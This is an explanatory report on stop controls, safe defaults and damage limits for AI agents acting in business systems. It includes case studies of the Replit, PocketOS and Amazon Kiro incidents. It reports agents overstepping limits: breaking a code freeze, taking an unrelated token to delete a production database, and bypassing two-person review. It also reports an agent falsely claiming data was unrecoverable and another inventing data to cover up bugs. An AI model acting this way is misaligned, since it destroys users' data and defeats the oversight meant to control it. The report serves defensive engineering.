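# Stop controls, safe defaults and damage limits for AI agents that change business systems

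## Business agents and the three kinds of limit on them

A business agent is software that uses a language model to take actions in a company's live systems, unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions. It might refund a customer, correct an address, deploy a new version of a website or delete a cloud server that looks unused. The records and settings it changes, such as orders, payments, customer data and live infrastructure, make up the company's business state.

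A chatbot's mistake is usually wrong information, which the reader can still check. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should decline to act, describes an agent's failure as operational. A deleted record or a committed payment persists whatever the agent does next. Companies have three kinds of protection against this. Stop controls halt an agent. Safe defaults are settings that make a mistake harmless or reversible. Limits on blast radius restrict how much damage any one action can do. These protections fail in different circumstances. For example, even an excellent stop control may not act in time if an agent can delete a database in one second.

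### From a proposed action to a changed system

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The company's software passes the message to the model with a list of tools, which are operations the software can carry out, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an e-mail. The model outputs a structured request that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything on its own. Ordinary software reads the request and runs the operation, in this case by calling the payment company with a credential, a key or token that proves the caller's right to act. The payment company then moves the money. The software returns the result to the model, which requests another tool or finishes.

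Once an agent holds a credential for production systems, its reasoning determines which changes reach them, according to *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents in company infrastructure. The receiving system checks who is calling, but not whether anyone approved the particular change. In one of the paper's failure cases, an agent has approval to take a test server out of service and uses that permission to request the same change to a production database server.

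Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment it runs in. For an agent that files travel expenses, the harness might require a flag on any expense above $100, and the model could read a receipt but not submit it without access to the expense system. A company that buys its model from someone else can still make many of the choices about the other three parts, which contain most of the protections.

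### The terms of art

| Term | Meaning | Business example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control | A means of halting an agent's actions, whether a person presses it (a kill switch) or a rule trips it | A support manager disables the refund agent from a dashboard |
| Circuit breaker | A stop control that trips by itself when a measured pattern crosses a threshold | Refunds halt after five payment errors in a row |
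| Safe default | A setting that limits harm unless someone deliberately changes it | A new agent can read customer records but not edit them |
| Approval gate | A step at which an action waits for a person's decision | A refund above $500 waits for a supervisor |
| Soft delete | A deletion that takes effect only after a waiting period in which someone can undo it | A closed customer account stays recoverable for 30 days |
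| Blast radius | Everything that one action or one credential can damage | One key opens the order databases of every region |
| Scoped credential | A key or token that permits only named operations on named resources | A key issues refunds for one shop and does nothing else |
| Commit point | The moment after which the software that took an action can no longer withdraw it | The payment company accepts a refund |
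| Action in flight | An action already under way when someone orders a stop | A refund request leaves one second before the stop |
| Compensating action | A new action that offsets one that nobody can undo | A new charge reverses a mistaken refund |
| Business owner | The person or team answerable for a live business system and its records | The head of payments |
| Development owner | The person or team answerable for the agent, its tools, its credentials and the route by which changes reach live systems | The engineers who maintain the refund agent |

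People use the term "kill switch" broadly. The trade publication TechTarget applies it to both a hard stop, which cuts the agent's connections and revokes its keys, and a soft pause, which suspends one troublesome session and leaves the rest running. For a support agent that issues refunds outside policy, TechTarget suggests a switch that disables the agent, revokes its access to tools and halts open sessions.

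*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of agents, requires an emergency stop to actually halt ongoing work. This is hard because rejecting an action has no effect after its commit point, which Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, places where a mail system accepts an e-mail for delivery or a request captures a payment. Even before that point, a stop may not take effect in time. The comparison of agent frameworks in *Airlock* (2026) notes that under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancel request may ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a reply may be lost after a successful commit, so an agent that receives no answer and tries again can pay the same refund twice unless the payment system recognises the duplicate.

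### When each protection works

A limit on blast radius is set before the agent acts. Someone issues a scoped credential or separates test systems from production, and the agent then cannot cause certain kinds of damage, however it behaves. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes such limits as nested: a sandbox around the running process, then restrictions on files, network access, the rate of calls and total spending. Tighter limits also leave the agent able to do less. Microsoft gives a reason to accept this tradeoff in its account of a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. It says that better models will make mistakes rarer, but that the damage from the remaining mistakes will spread just as far.

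Safe defaults apply at the moment an agent acts. In Microsoft's production setting, the agent can read without approval but needs approval to write, and the system blocks its deletes. In one of the failures behind the redesign, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway, relying on a stored case in which a shutdown had been safe. The agent was authorized to shut the machine down, but it had no rule against acting when a check was unfinished. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber agencies, recommends a similar rule, that agents should by default stop and pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

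*POLAR* (2026) uses a stricter default, with a gate that blocks any tool call if there is no acceptable way to undo it. In the paper's tests on airline tasks, average scores rose for four of the six agents and did not improve for the other two. This is mildly encouraging evidence that such a gate need not make agents useless, but an airline benchmark is very different from a company's payment system.

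Stop controls work during a run of actions, after something has started to go wrong. Their advantage is that nobody needs to have foreseen the particular mistake. However, a person or rule must still notice it, and by then some of the harm has usually happened. *Cordon* (2026) sorts protections into five stages, from before planning to after an action takes effect, and finds the same trade-off across all of them. Early stages can block damage, while later ones have more behaviour to inspect but may come too late for anything irreversible.

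The three kinds of limit overlap. Someone sets a spending cap in advance and software checks it at each payment, and once the cap is used up, it halts further payments much as a circuit breaker would.

### What a mistake costs before the stop

How much a stop control saves depends on how quickly the losses build up. A workable estimate is:

Loss = (actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to detect and stop) + loss from actions in flight

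An agent that misreads the refund policy and issues thirty wrong refunds a minute at $60 each loses $1,800 a minute. If the company needs eight minutes to notice and two more to halt the agent, it loses $18,000, plus $60 for every refund still being processed. This estimate assumes the company recovers none of the money. If it can recover some through compensating charges, the loss per refund is smaller, but those charges bill customers who did nothing wrong.

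Detection time is easy to underestimate. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a Google guide to estimating the cost of outages, counts it up to the moment a person knows of the problem, including any delays in the data. A log system that takes five minutes to ingest records adds five minutes to every alert. For the refund agent, those five minutes alone cost $9,000. Automation shortens the response, but Sachto adds that even an automatic remedy takes time to work.

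Some failures have warning signs. Agents can drift towards a violation through a series of small, sensible-looking steps. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting agents, cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps ahead. With such a monitor, a circuit breaker could trip before any loss. The refund agent's failure has no such warning signs, because its first wrong refund looks like any other refund.

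Suppose the company adds a cap of $2,000 an hour, which the software checks before each refund. The software then allows 33 refunds, totaling $1,980, and refuses the 34th because it would bring the total to $2,040. The agent reaches this limit in 66 seconds, and the loss stays at $1,980 for the rest of that hour even if nobody notices. To do as well with a stop control alone, the company would have to detect the fault and halt the agent within 66 seconds. But the cap resets every hour, so eight unattended hours would cost $15,840, and somebody still has to stop the agent. Until then, the software also refuses refunds to customers with a good claim whenever the cap has been reached.

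### When the first action does all the damage

This arithmetic does not apply to a single deletion. Suppose an agent deletes an order database whose loss would cost the company $200,000. The agent acts only once, so the rate is irrelevant, and stopping it after ten seconds leaves the same $200,000 loss as stopping it after ten minutes. PocketOS had this kind of accident in 2026, when a coding agent deleted the company's live database. A company can guard against such an action by withholding the permission to delete, delaying the deletion with a soft delete, or keeping a separate backup that the agent's credential cannot reach.

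These limits are not equally good. An agent without permission to delete data can't delete it. If the company relies on a backup instead, the deletion still happens, and the company pays for the hours spent restoring the data and loses any records that arrived after the last copy. Some actions have no useful backup. Snapshot software can restore files, databases and settings inside a company, but an executive at Rubrik, which sells such software, conceded in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside the company are harder to undo.

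Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' software and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls, although the category includes actions as minor as e-mailing a customer. The figures also warrant caution because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, the data end in early 2026, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent, so the sample contains relatively little of the work in which agents handle refunds and customer records.

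The rarity of failures is also a poor guide to their size. Among the coding-agent failures in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), nearly 60% did high or critical damage. These are only reported incidents, so the mild ones are probably missing, and the figure does not measure how often agents fail. One of the cases falls between the refund and the deletion. An agent set up an enterprise-grade database for 35 megabytes of data, and the mistake cost $2,400 over six months. This single action added about $400 to the loss each month. Halting the agent would not have stopped the charges, because they came from the setting it had left in place. Someone had to find that setting and reverse it.

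### How the harm spreads

So far the loss has stayed within one system, but shared storage is one way it can spread. If several products keep their records in the same place, one deletion takes them all down, along with any backup stored there. A company may believe it has two copies of its data when a single credential can delete both.

An agent can also cause widespread damage through settings that software copies everywhere at once. Large services normally survive local faults. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the company's isolation of faults makes it very likely that at least part of a service is running somewhere in the world at any given time. A wrong setting that reaches every region within seconds defeats that isolation because all the regions then share the fault. Sachto advises avoiding global changes and releasing each change gradually, over hours, days or weeks, so that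 a problem shows up before it reaches all users. An agent with permission to change a global setting can bypass this gradual release in one call.

An agent can also harm people who depend on the system but never dealt with the agent. When an agent causes a company's booking or payment service to fail, the company's business customers cannot serve their own customers, and they have no stop control over the agent. Smaller effects can also fall on outsiders. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

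Finally, a company may run many copies of an agent, and copies with the same model and instructions are likely to repeat the same error, whereas human clerks who misread a policy tend to misread it in different ways. Errors can also spread between agents that rely on each other's output. In a scenario from the Australian guidance, other agents come to trust a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can approve payments without setting off an alert. With twenty copies of the refund agent, the loss rises from $1,800 to $36,000 a minute. A cap of $2,000 an hour on each copy would let through $39,600 an hour in total. A single cap of $2,000 an hour on the payment account would hold the total to $1,980, provided that the software counts each refund before it admits the next. Otherwise, twenty copies could read the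 same running total at the same moment and each issue another refund, together exceeding the cap.

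## Two coding agents that deleted live databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

In two incidents, coding agents finished deleting live databases before anyone noticed. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a website where people build software by describing what they want, wiped the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which sells software to car rental firms, deleted the production database that the company's customers were using. Both owners recovered their data from copies that the hosting platform had kept, though neither knew at first that those copies were usable.

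### Lemkin's freeze and the deletion

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. He spent more than 100 hours on the app and posted about it almost daily. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, after $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. He soon complained that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and reports. He imposed what he called a "code and action freeze", a written directive that allowed no more changes without explicit permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

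On 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted the database anyway. In the company's own account, SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the loss comes to 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr also counts eleven warnings in capital letters against unauthorised changes. (The Register places Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings beside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.)

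After the deletion, the agent produced a message wrongly stating that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every earlier version. By 19 July Lemkin had found that the rollback worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. A Replit executive told IT Brew that the database had snapshots and could be restored with one click. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. SaaStr believes the false message nearly prevented the recovery. A company therefore needs recovery instructions that its staff can find without asking the agent.

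Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The Stack noted that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it doubted that a project built so quickly should be called "production". But Masad acknowledged the central fact in a post that Fortune quoted, writing that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database.

### Why a written freeze is not an enforced one

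Lemkin imposed the freeze by typing instructions in the chat. The platform passes these to the model with the rest of the conversation, and they affect which outputs are likely. If the model still outputs a command that changes the database, the surrounding software runs it without checking the chat for instructions that forbid it. Repeating the instruction eleven times or writing it in capitals may well make violations rarer, but it doesn't add a check between the command and the database.

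The system that receives the agent's commands has to enforce the freeze, so that forbidden commands fail even if the model keeps producing them. For example, if someone revoked the agent's write permission, the database would reject every change the agent attempted. The release system could also block new versions of the app until a named person lifts a lock.

Lemkin had no such switch. SaaStr says a true code freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture at the time, and The Register reports that on 20 July, seconds after he posted that complaint, the agent broke the freeze again. Masad promised a planning-only mode, where users can discuss the project with the agent without risk to the code. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it amounted to a freeze. The mode lets users avoid changes only while they stay in it, but a company that freezes its systems usually wants to block changes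 by any route, whoever opens a session and in whatever mode.

### Separate databases for development and production

The freeze's failure did so much damage because the agent was building the app against live data, so any experiment could affect the business. SaaStr says it never occurred to the team that the preview and development versions shared one database.

Replit began to separate development and production databases within days of the deletion. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as a beta at first. According to Replit's *Development and production* documentation, each published app now has one database for development and another for production. The app's code finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which holds one address in the agent's workspace and a different one in the published app. An agent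 that empties the database during a working session therefore empties the development database. It can read live records only through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes.

The agent's work must still reach the live system. If the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes the same column from production. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of the production database, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. This protection depends on how carefully the user reviews the changes. Replit warns, for instance, that a user who renames a column and does not confirm the rename when publishing will lose the data in it.

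Replit's rule that the agent cannot modify production applies to the production database that Replit manages, but some apps use an outside database through a connection that the user has stored separately. Under Replit's older system, a copy of an app also kept the original's database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

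### PocketOS: from a mismatched credential to an empty database

PocketOS already had separate environments, and its agent was working in staging, the test copy of the system, as it should have been. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent was doing a routine task when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password did not match the service it was meant for, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

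The agent tried to clear the fault by deleting a volume, the disk where a hosted database keeps its files. PocketOS rented its infrastructure from Railway, a hosting company whose API accepts commands from software that presents a valid token. The agent had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one request containing the volumeDelete operation and a volume's identifier. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

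Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main steps. He writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the API treated the request like any other. The volume's backups disappeared at the same time. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

Crane's post implies that the deletion happened on Friday 24 April. He mentions an announcement Railway made on 23 April, the day before the incident, and says the loss happened on a Friday afternoon. Some press reports give the 25th, apparently because he posted that day. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

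On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the staff had no record of them. Three months of reservations and new sign-ups were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. The payment company Stripe still had accounts for the newest customers and kept billing them, but they were not in the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

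### The confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the answer as a written confession. According to this text, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, did not verify this, and violated every principle it had received. Lemkin's agent had produced a similar account, which included the claim that it "panicked", and it rated the damage 95 out of 100 when he asked for a score.

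These texts are poor evidence of why either agent acted. A language model asked to explain an earlier action generates a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which by then includes the action, the rules and the user's complaint. Nothing in that process connects the explanation to what caused the action. The Replit agent also stated, incorrectly, that the database was beyond recovery. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database* advised some caution about the details for this reason. Others took the text at face value. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the head of the security company Keeper Security finds the agent's explanation revealing and concludes that the incident was a failure of access control. His conclusion is reasonable, but the token and the API call are enough to support it without the agent's explanation.

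Crane says the rules in the confession match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. One of them forbids destructive commands in git, the software that keeps versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A person would probably see that the rule's purpose also covers databases, but a program that enforced it literally would have allowed the deletion, because a request to a hosting company is not a git command. Like Lemkin's rules, PocketOS's were only text, and the most relevant one also named the wrong kind of command.

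Cursor also advertises protections that do more than instruct the model, including guardrails against commands that could damage production, but they did not stop this call. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves. Software enforcement can evidently fail too, but engineers can find such a bug and test whether they have fixed it, which nobody can do for a sentence in a prompt.

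### Was every token "effectively root"?

Crane's most serious charge against Railway is that all its tokens effectively had root, or unlimited, access. He says Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

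Railway's *Public API* lists the token types, and its *Scopes and user consent* covers the access that users grant to outside applications through a system called OAuth.

| Type of access | What it reaches | Could it reach PocketOS's live volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the user's account | Yes. The agent found a token of this type |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if the database belonged to that workspace |
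| Project token | One environment in one project | Only if someone issued it for production |
| OAuth | What the user agrees to share, up to the user's own role | Only if the user shared that project and had a role that could delete volumes |

Crane was wrong about environments and resources, at least as the documentation now stands. A project token for staging would not have worked on the live database. He seems to have been right about operations, because none of these token types is limited to a single operation such as editing domains, and the OAuth permissions follow a person's role. The domains he was managing presumably belonged to live services, so the narrowest token for that job would have been a project token for production, which might also have allowed deleting production volumes. Railway later instructed agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job. This is sound advice,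 but even that token can allow more than the job requires.

Crane also says that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. Railway's interface gave him no warning when he created it. If a service gives tokens the broadest permissions unless users choose otherwise, many people will have such tokens on their laptops, where an agent with file access can find them. This differs from an agent inheriting the permissions of the engineer who starts it, because nobody here had meant the agent to have any access to Railway.

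### Forty-eight hours in the dashboard, none in the API

When someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours. Railway sent an e-mail with a link to undo it. This soft delete did not apply to deletions through the API, which took effect at once.

Railway knew about this behavior before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another Railway customer found that two volumes attached to the same database were preventing it from starting, and deleted the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied in the customer's thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), that the API deletes immediately and permanently, that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard, and that the API documentation says so.

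Abdelwahab explains that programs calling Railway's API expected an operation to run once they had proved their identity and requested it, and that automatic deployment scripts depend on this. The design was defensible while most callers were scripts that an engineer had written and tested in advance. An agent, however, composes its request on the spot from its interpretation of a task, and may never have run that request before. Under this design, a person at a screen, who could see the volume's name and had time to reconsider, had two days to undo a mistake. Software had no such delay, although it needed one at least as much.

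Railway fixed this within the week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announces that volume deletions over the API now also take effect after 48 hours, and gives the PocketOS incident as the reason. Railway delayed backup deletions too. The delay now applies to the operation itself, however an agent calls it.

The 48-hour protection still has gaps. On 7 May a customer accidentally replaced a database volume and asked for help. The reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) said that the 48 hours apply to deleted volumes, and distinguished deletion from wiping, which empties a volume but leaves it in place. *Backups*, in Railway's current documentation, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent trying to reset a faulty database could as easily wipe the volume as delete it.

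### Where the backups were

Crane says the backups disappeared because Railway stored them in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab writes that the old API path deleted the backup entries along with the volume, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups. The two accounts are compatible, because a backup that only Railway's engineers could see would have looked the same to Crane as one that no longer existed.

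Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. News of the recovery came on the Sunday, after a wait of about two days that included the busy Saturday. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

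Other customers could not count on this. The one who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April had asked whether Railway held any snapshot, and the employee who replied in that thread offered none. Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib wrote about it. Outsiders cannot know whether that publicity affected Railway's response to Crane, or whether the earlier customer got help elsewhere, but a company should plan only on backups that it knows about and can restore itself.

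Customers had noticed the weakness before. In an earlier forum thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny described often wiping test volumes and fearing that they would one day wipe the production volume and its backups with it. Another customer replied that protecting the backups did not seem possible.

### What each control would have prevented by itself

A token limited to editing domains, or to the staging environment, would have prevented the PocketOS deletion because Railway's system would have refused the call. Limiting a token's scope is the only control here that avoids even a brief outage without needing anyone's attention at the time. Its weakness is that someone must choose the right scope beforehand for every token, including those created in a hurry for a small job. For Lemkin, the equivalent was a database credential without permission to change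 production, which the separation of databases now provides by default.

If the API had delayed the deletion by two days, as the dashboard does, the agent would still have taken PocketOS offline, because the live service would have lost its disk. But Crane knew of the problem within minutes, so he could have undone the deletion and lost perhaps an hour of business. The delay would have worked even with the same agent and the same overpowered token. However, it only helps if someone notices in time. A deletion on a Friday afternoon would become final on Sunday afternoon, before a firm that closes for the weekend reopened. Replit allows seven days to undo the removal of a whole production database, which gives people more time to notice, though any such delay also keeps data that someone may have had a good reason to erase.

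Lemkin's agent ran commands inside the database that deleted its records but left the disk in place, so a soft delete on volumes would not have helped him. Replit's rollback could reverse that kind of damage because it saved the state of the database itself.

**A separate backup** would not have prevented the outage either, but it would have changed what PocketOS lost. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* compares three ways to protect Postgres, a common type of database. Snapshots of the volume allow recovery from mistakes in the data. A continuous archive of changes can restore the database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks. A logical dump exports the whole database to a file that the customer can keep anywhere. If someone deletes the volume or the project, only dumps stored offsite survive.

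The guide's example makes a dump every day at 03:00. With daily dumps, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings instead of three months, plus the time needed to restore the file. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, storing thirty daily copies of a 10-gigabyte dump would cost $4.50 a month, plus some transfer charges. Where the copies are kept matters more than the price. Railway suggests either one of its own storage buckets or a store with another provider, but a token that covers the whole account may well reach a bucket in that account. Only a copy with another provider is clearly safe from the token that the PocketOS agent found. Railway also advises customers to practise a restore and record how long it took and how old the copy was, both of which Crane learned during the emergency.

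Crane wants every destructive operation to require **a confirmation that an agent cannot complete**, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or e-mail. The text message is the strongest of these because a message to a person's phone is much harder for an agent to answer. An agent can easily type a name, and the request that deleted the database already contained the volume's identifier. It could also approve the deletion by e-mail if it had access to the inbox.

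Such a message would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion if it had described what would be lost. A request to delete the live database of a running business during a routine staging task would surprise almost anyone, but a request that named only "volume 3d2c42fb" might not. The customer who lost a database on 13 April reported making the deletion on purpose, having mistaken one volume for another. That customer would presumably have confirmed the request, but a delay would have helped.

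Requiring approval for every deletion would also break the automation that Abdelwahab says customers rely on, because nobody is there to answer a text message when a deployment script runs at night. A soft delete delays the permanent deletion instead, so the script can continue without waiting for approval.

Railway's dashboard has a feature called staged changes, which holds edits to a project in a list until someone presses deploy. Railway's own agent makes its changes this way. In May 2026 a customer reported that this agent had wiped a production database (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed the word "Discarded" beside the volume's removal. The agent had proposed deleting the volume and had written as though the data were already gone, but nobody had deployed the change, so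 the database was still there.

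## Amazon's outages and the return of two-person review

Railway's staged changes wait for one person, but large software companies often use two-person review, which requires an engineer to get a colleague's approval before changing a live system. In December 2025, an agent at Amazon was working with one engineer's permissions and didn't need a colleague's approval, and a service went down. Amazon tightened its reviews after more outages in March 2026, although it said AI had little to do with those.

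### The Cost Explorer outage

The Financial Times reported the December outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

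An environment here is the set of servers, databases and settings that a service runs on. Engineers often describe one in a template so that software can rebuild it on demand. According to Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Kiro used CloudFormation, AWS's tool for this. Tearing down and rebuilding a test environment is an ordinary way to clear a fault, but doing the same to a live one may leave customers without service until the rebuild is finished.

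Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February, and its spokespeople added details in statements to reporters.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A customer-facing system, for 13 hours | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, "briefly" and in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | A misconfigured role, which could have caused the same fault with any tool or by hand |
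| Approval | Nobody had to approve the change besides the engineers involved | Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Other incidents | A second outage, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed in mainland China in December, that an engineer was using Kiro, that the engineer's permissions were too broad, and that AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon's rebuttal does not give the outage's duration or mention the deletion. The dispute over the second incident is about which part of the company had it. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere within Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

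Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, objects to "one of 39 regions". He says the fault took down Cost Explorer for AWS's entire China partition, which AWS runs separately from the rest of its cloud. Both descriptions could be true if the service ran from one region and served the other. Either way, the harm was small, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage had disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

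### How an agent gets past a check meant for two people

A company can send changes to its live systems through a release system that blocks each one until a second engineer approves it. This ensures review only if engineers have no other way to make changes. But companies often give some engineers a role that allows direct changes, for emergencies or old systems, and trust them to use it sparingly.

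An agent that inherits this role can also use the other route. Its command to delete an environment goes straight to the cloud service, which checks only the role's permissions. The release system doesn't receive the change, so it doesn't require the second approval. An engineer with the same role might still consult a colleague, out of habit or nervousness, before deleting something that customers are using. The agent will do so only if its instructions lead it to or the surrounding software forces it to.

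Kiro asks for authorization by default, but it asks the engineer who started it, which doesn't add a second reviewer. In ordinary review, the author has thought about the change and the reviewer looks at it afresh. When an agent writes the change and the engineer approves it, only one person has considered it, and that person may have read only a summary. Users can also configure which actions Kiro takes without asking. It isn't publicly known whether the engineer approved a request from Kiro in December or had configured it not to ask. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro had been configured not to ask.

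Amazon's remedy brings back review by a second person, but "peer review for production access" could mean two things. A colleague might approve each change, or might approve the engineer's access to production for an hour, during which an agent could run hundreds of commands that neither of them reads. Only approval of each change would reliably show a second person a plan to delete the environment.

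### The retail outages of 2 and 5 March

The March outages affected Amazon's shopping site, which a different part of the company runs. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week. Figures from internal documents have become public for two of them, and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives both sets.

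On 2 March, Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The fault reportedly produced about 1.6 million errors, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders across its marketplaces worldwide. On 5 March, the site and app failed for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to complete purchases, see prices or open their account details. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. It attributed this outage to an erroneous "software code deployment" and has not attributed it to AI.

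Amazon said in a second rebuttal, on 11 March, that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. It did not date the wiki incident. Roytburg's headline connects the bad advice to the retail website's crash, and the Wharton business school commentary *Governing AI Agents* discusses the six-hour failure and the advice as a single event. Amazon's statements do not support that connection. The advice may have led to the 2 March fault or to one of the incidents without published figures.

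Managers inside Amazon may have seen a broader problem. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers on 10 March. According to SoylentNews's copy of the report, the note described a "trend of incidents" whose characteristics included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also listed new uses of generative AI, without established safeguards, as a contributing factor. Roytburg adds that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the newspaper, which had seen both versions. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or someone may have checked the incidents and found the claim wrong. The note also covered a trend over several months, while Amazon's rebuttal covered a few recent outages, so both could be accurate.

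### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems, including ordering and payments, that it calls Tier 1 because their failure directly affects shoppers. Engineers had to get additional approvals before deploying a critical change, document it in an internal tool, and pass automated reliability checks based on Amazon's central engineering rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction" in a document that NDTV quotes from Business Insider's reporting.

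Reporters and Amazon disagree about a related rule. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Rogelberg (*Proceed with caution*, 2026) that these engineers do not need this approval. Its rebuttal also denies any new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI tools. This denial is compatible with the reset, which applies to systems regardless of the tool an engineer uses to change them.

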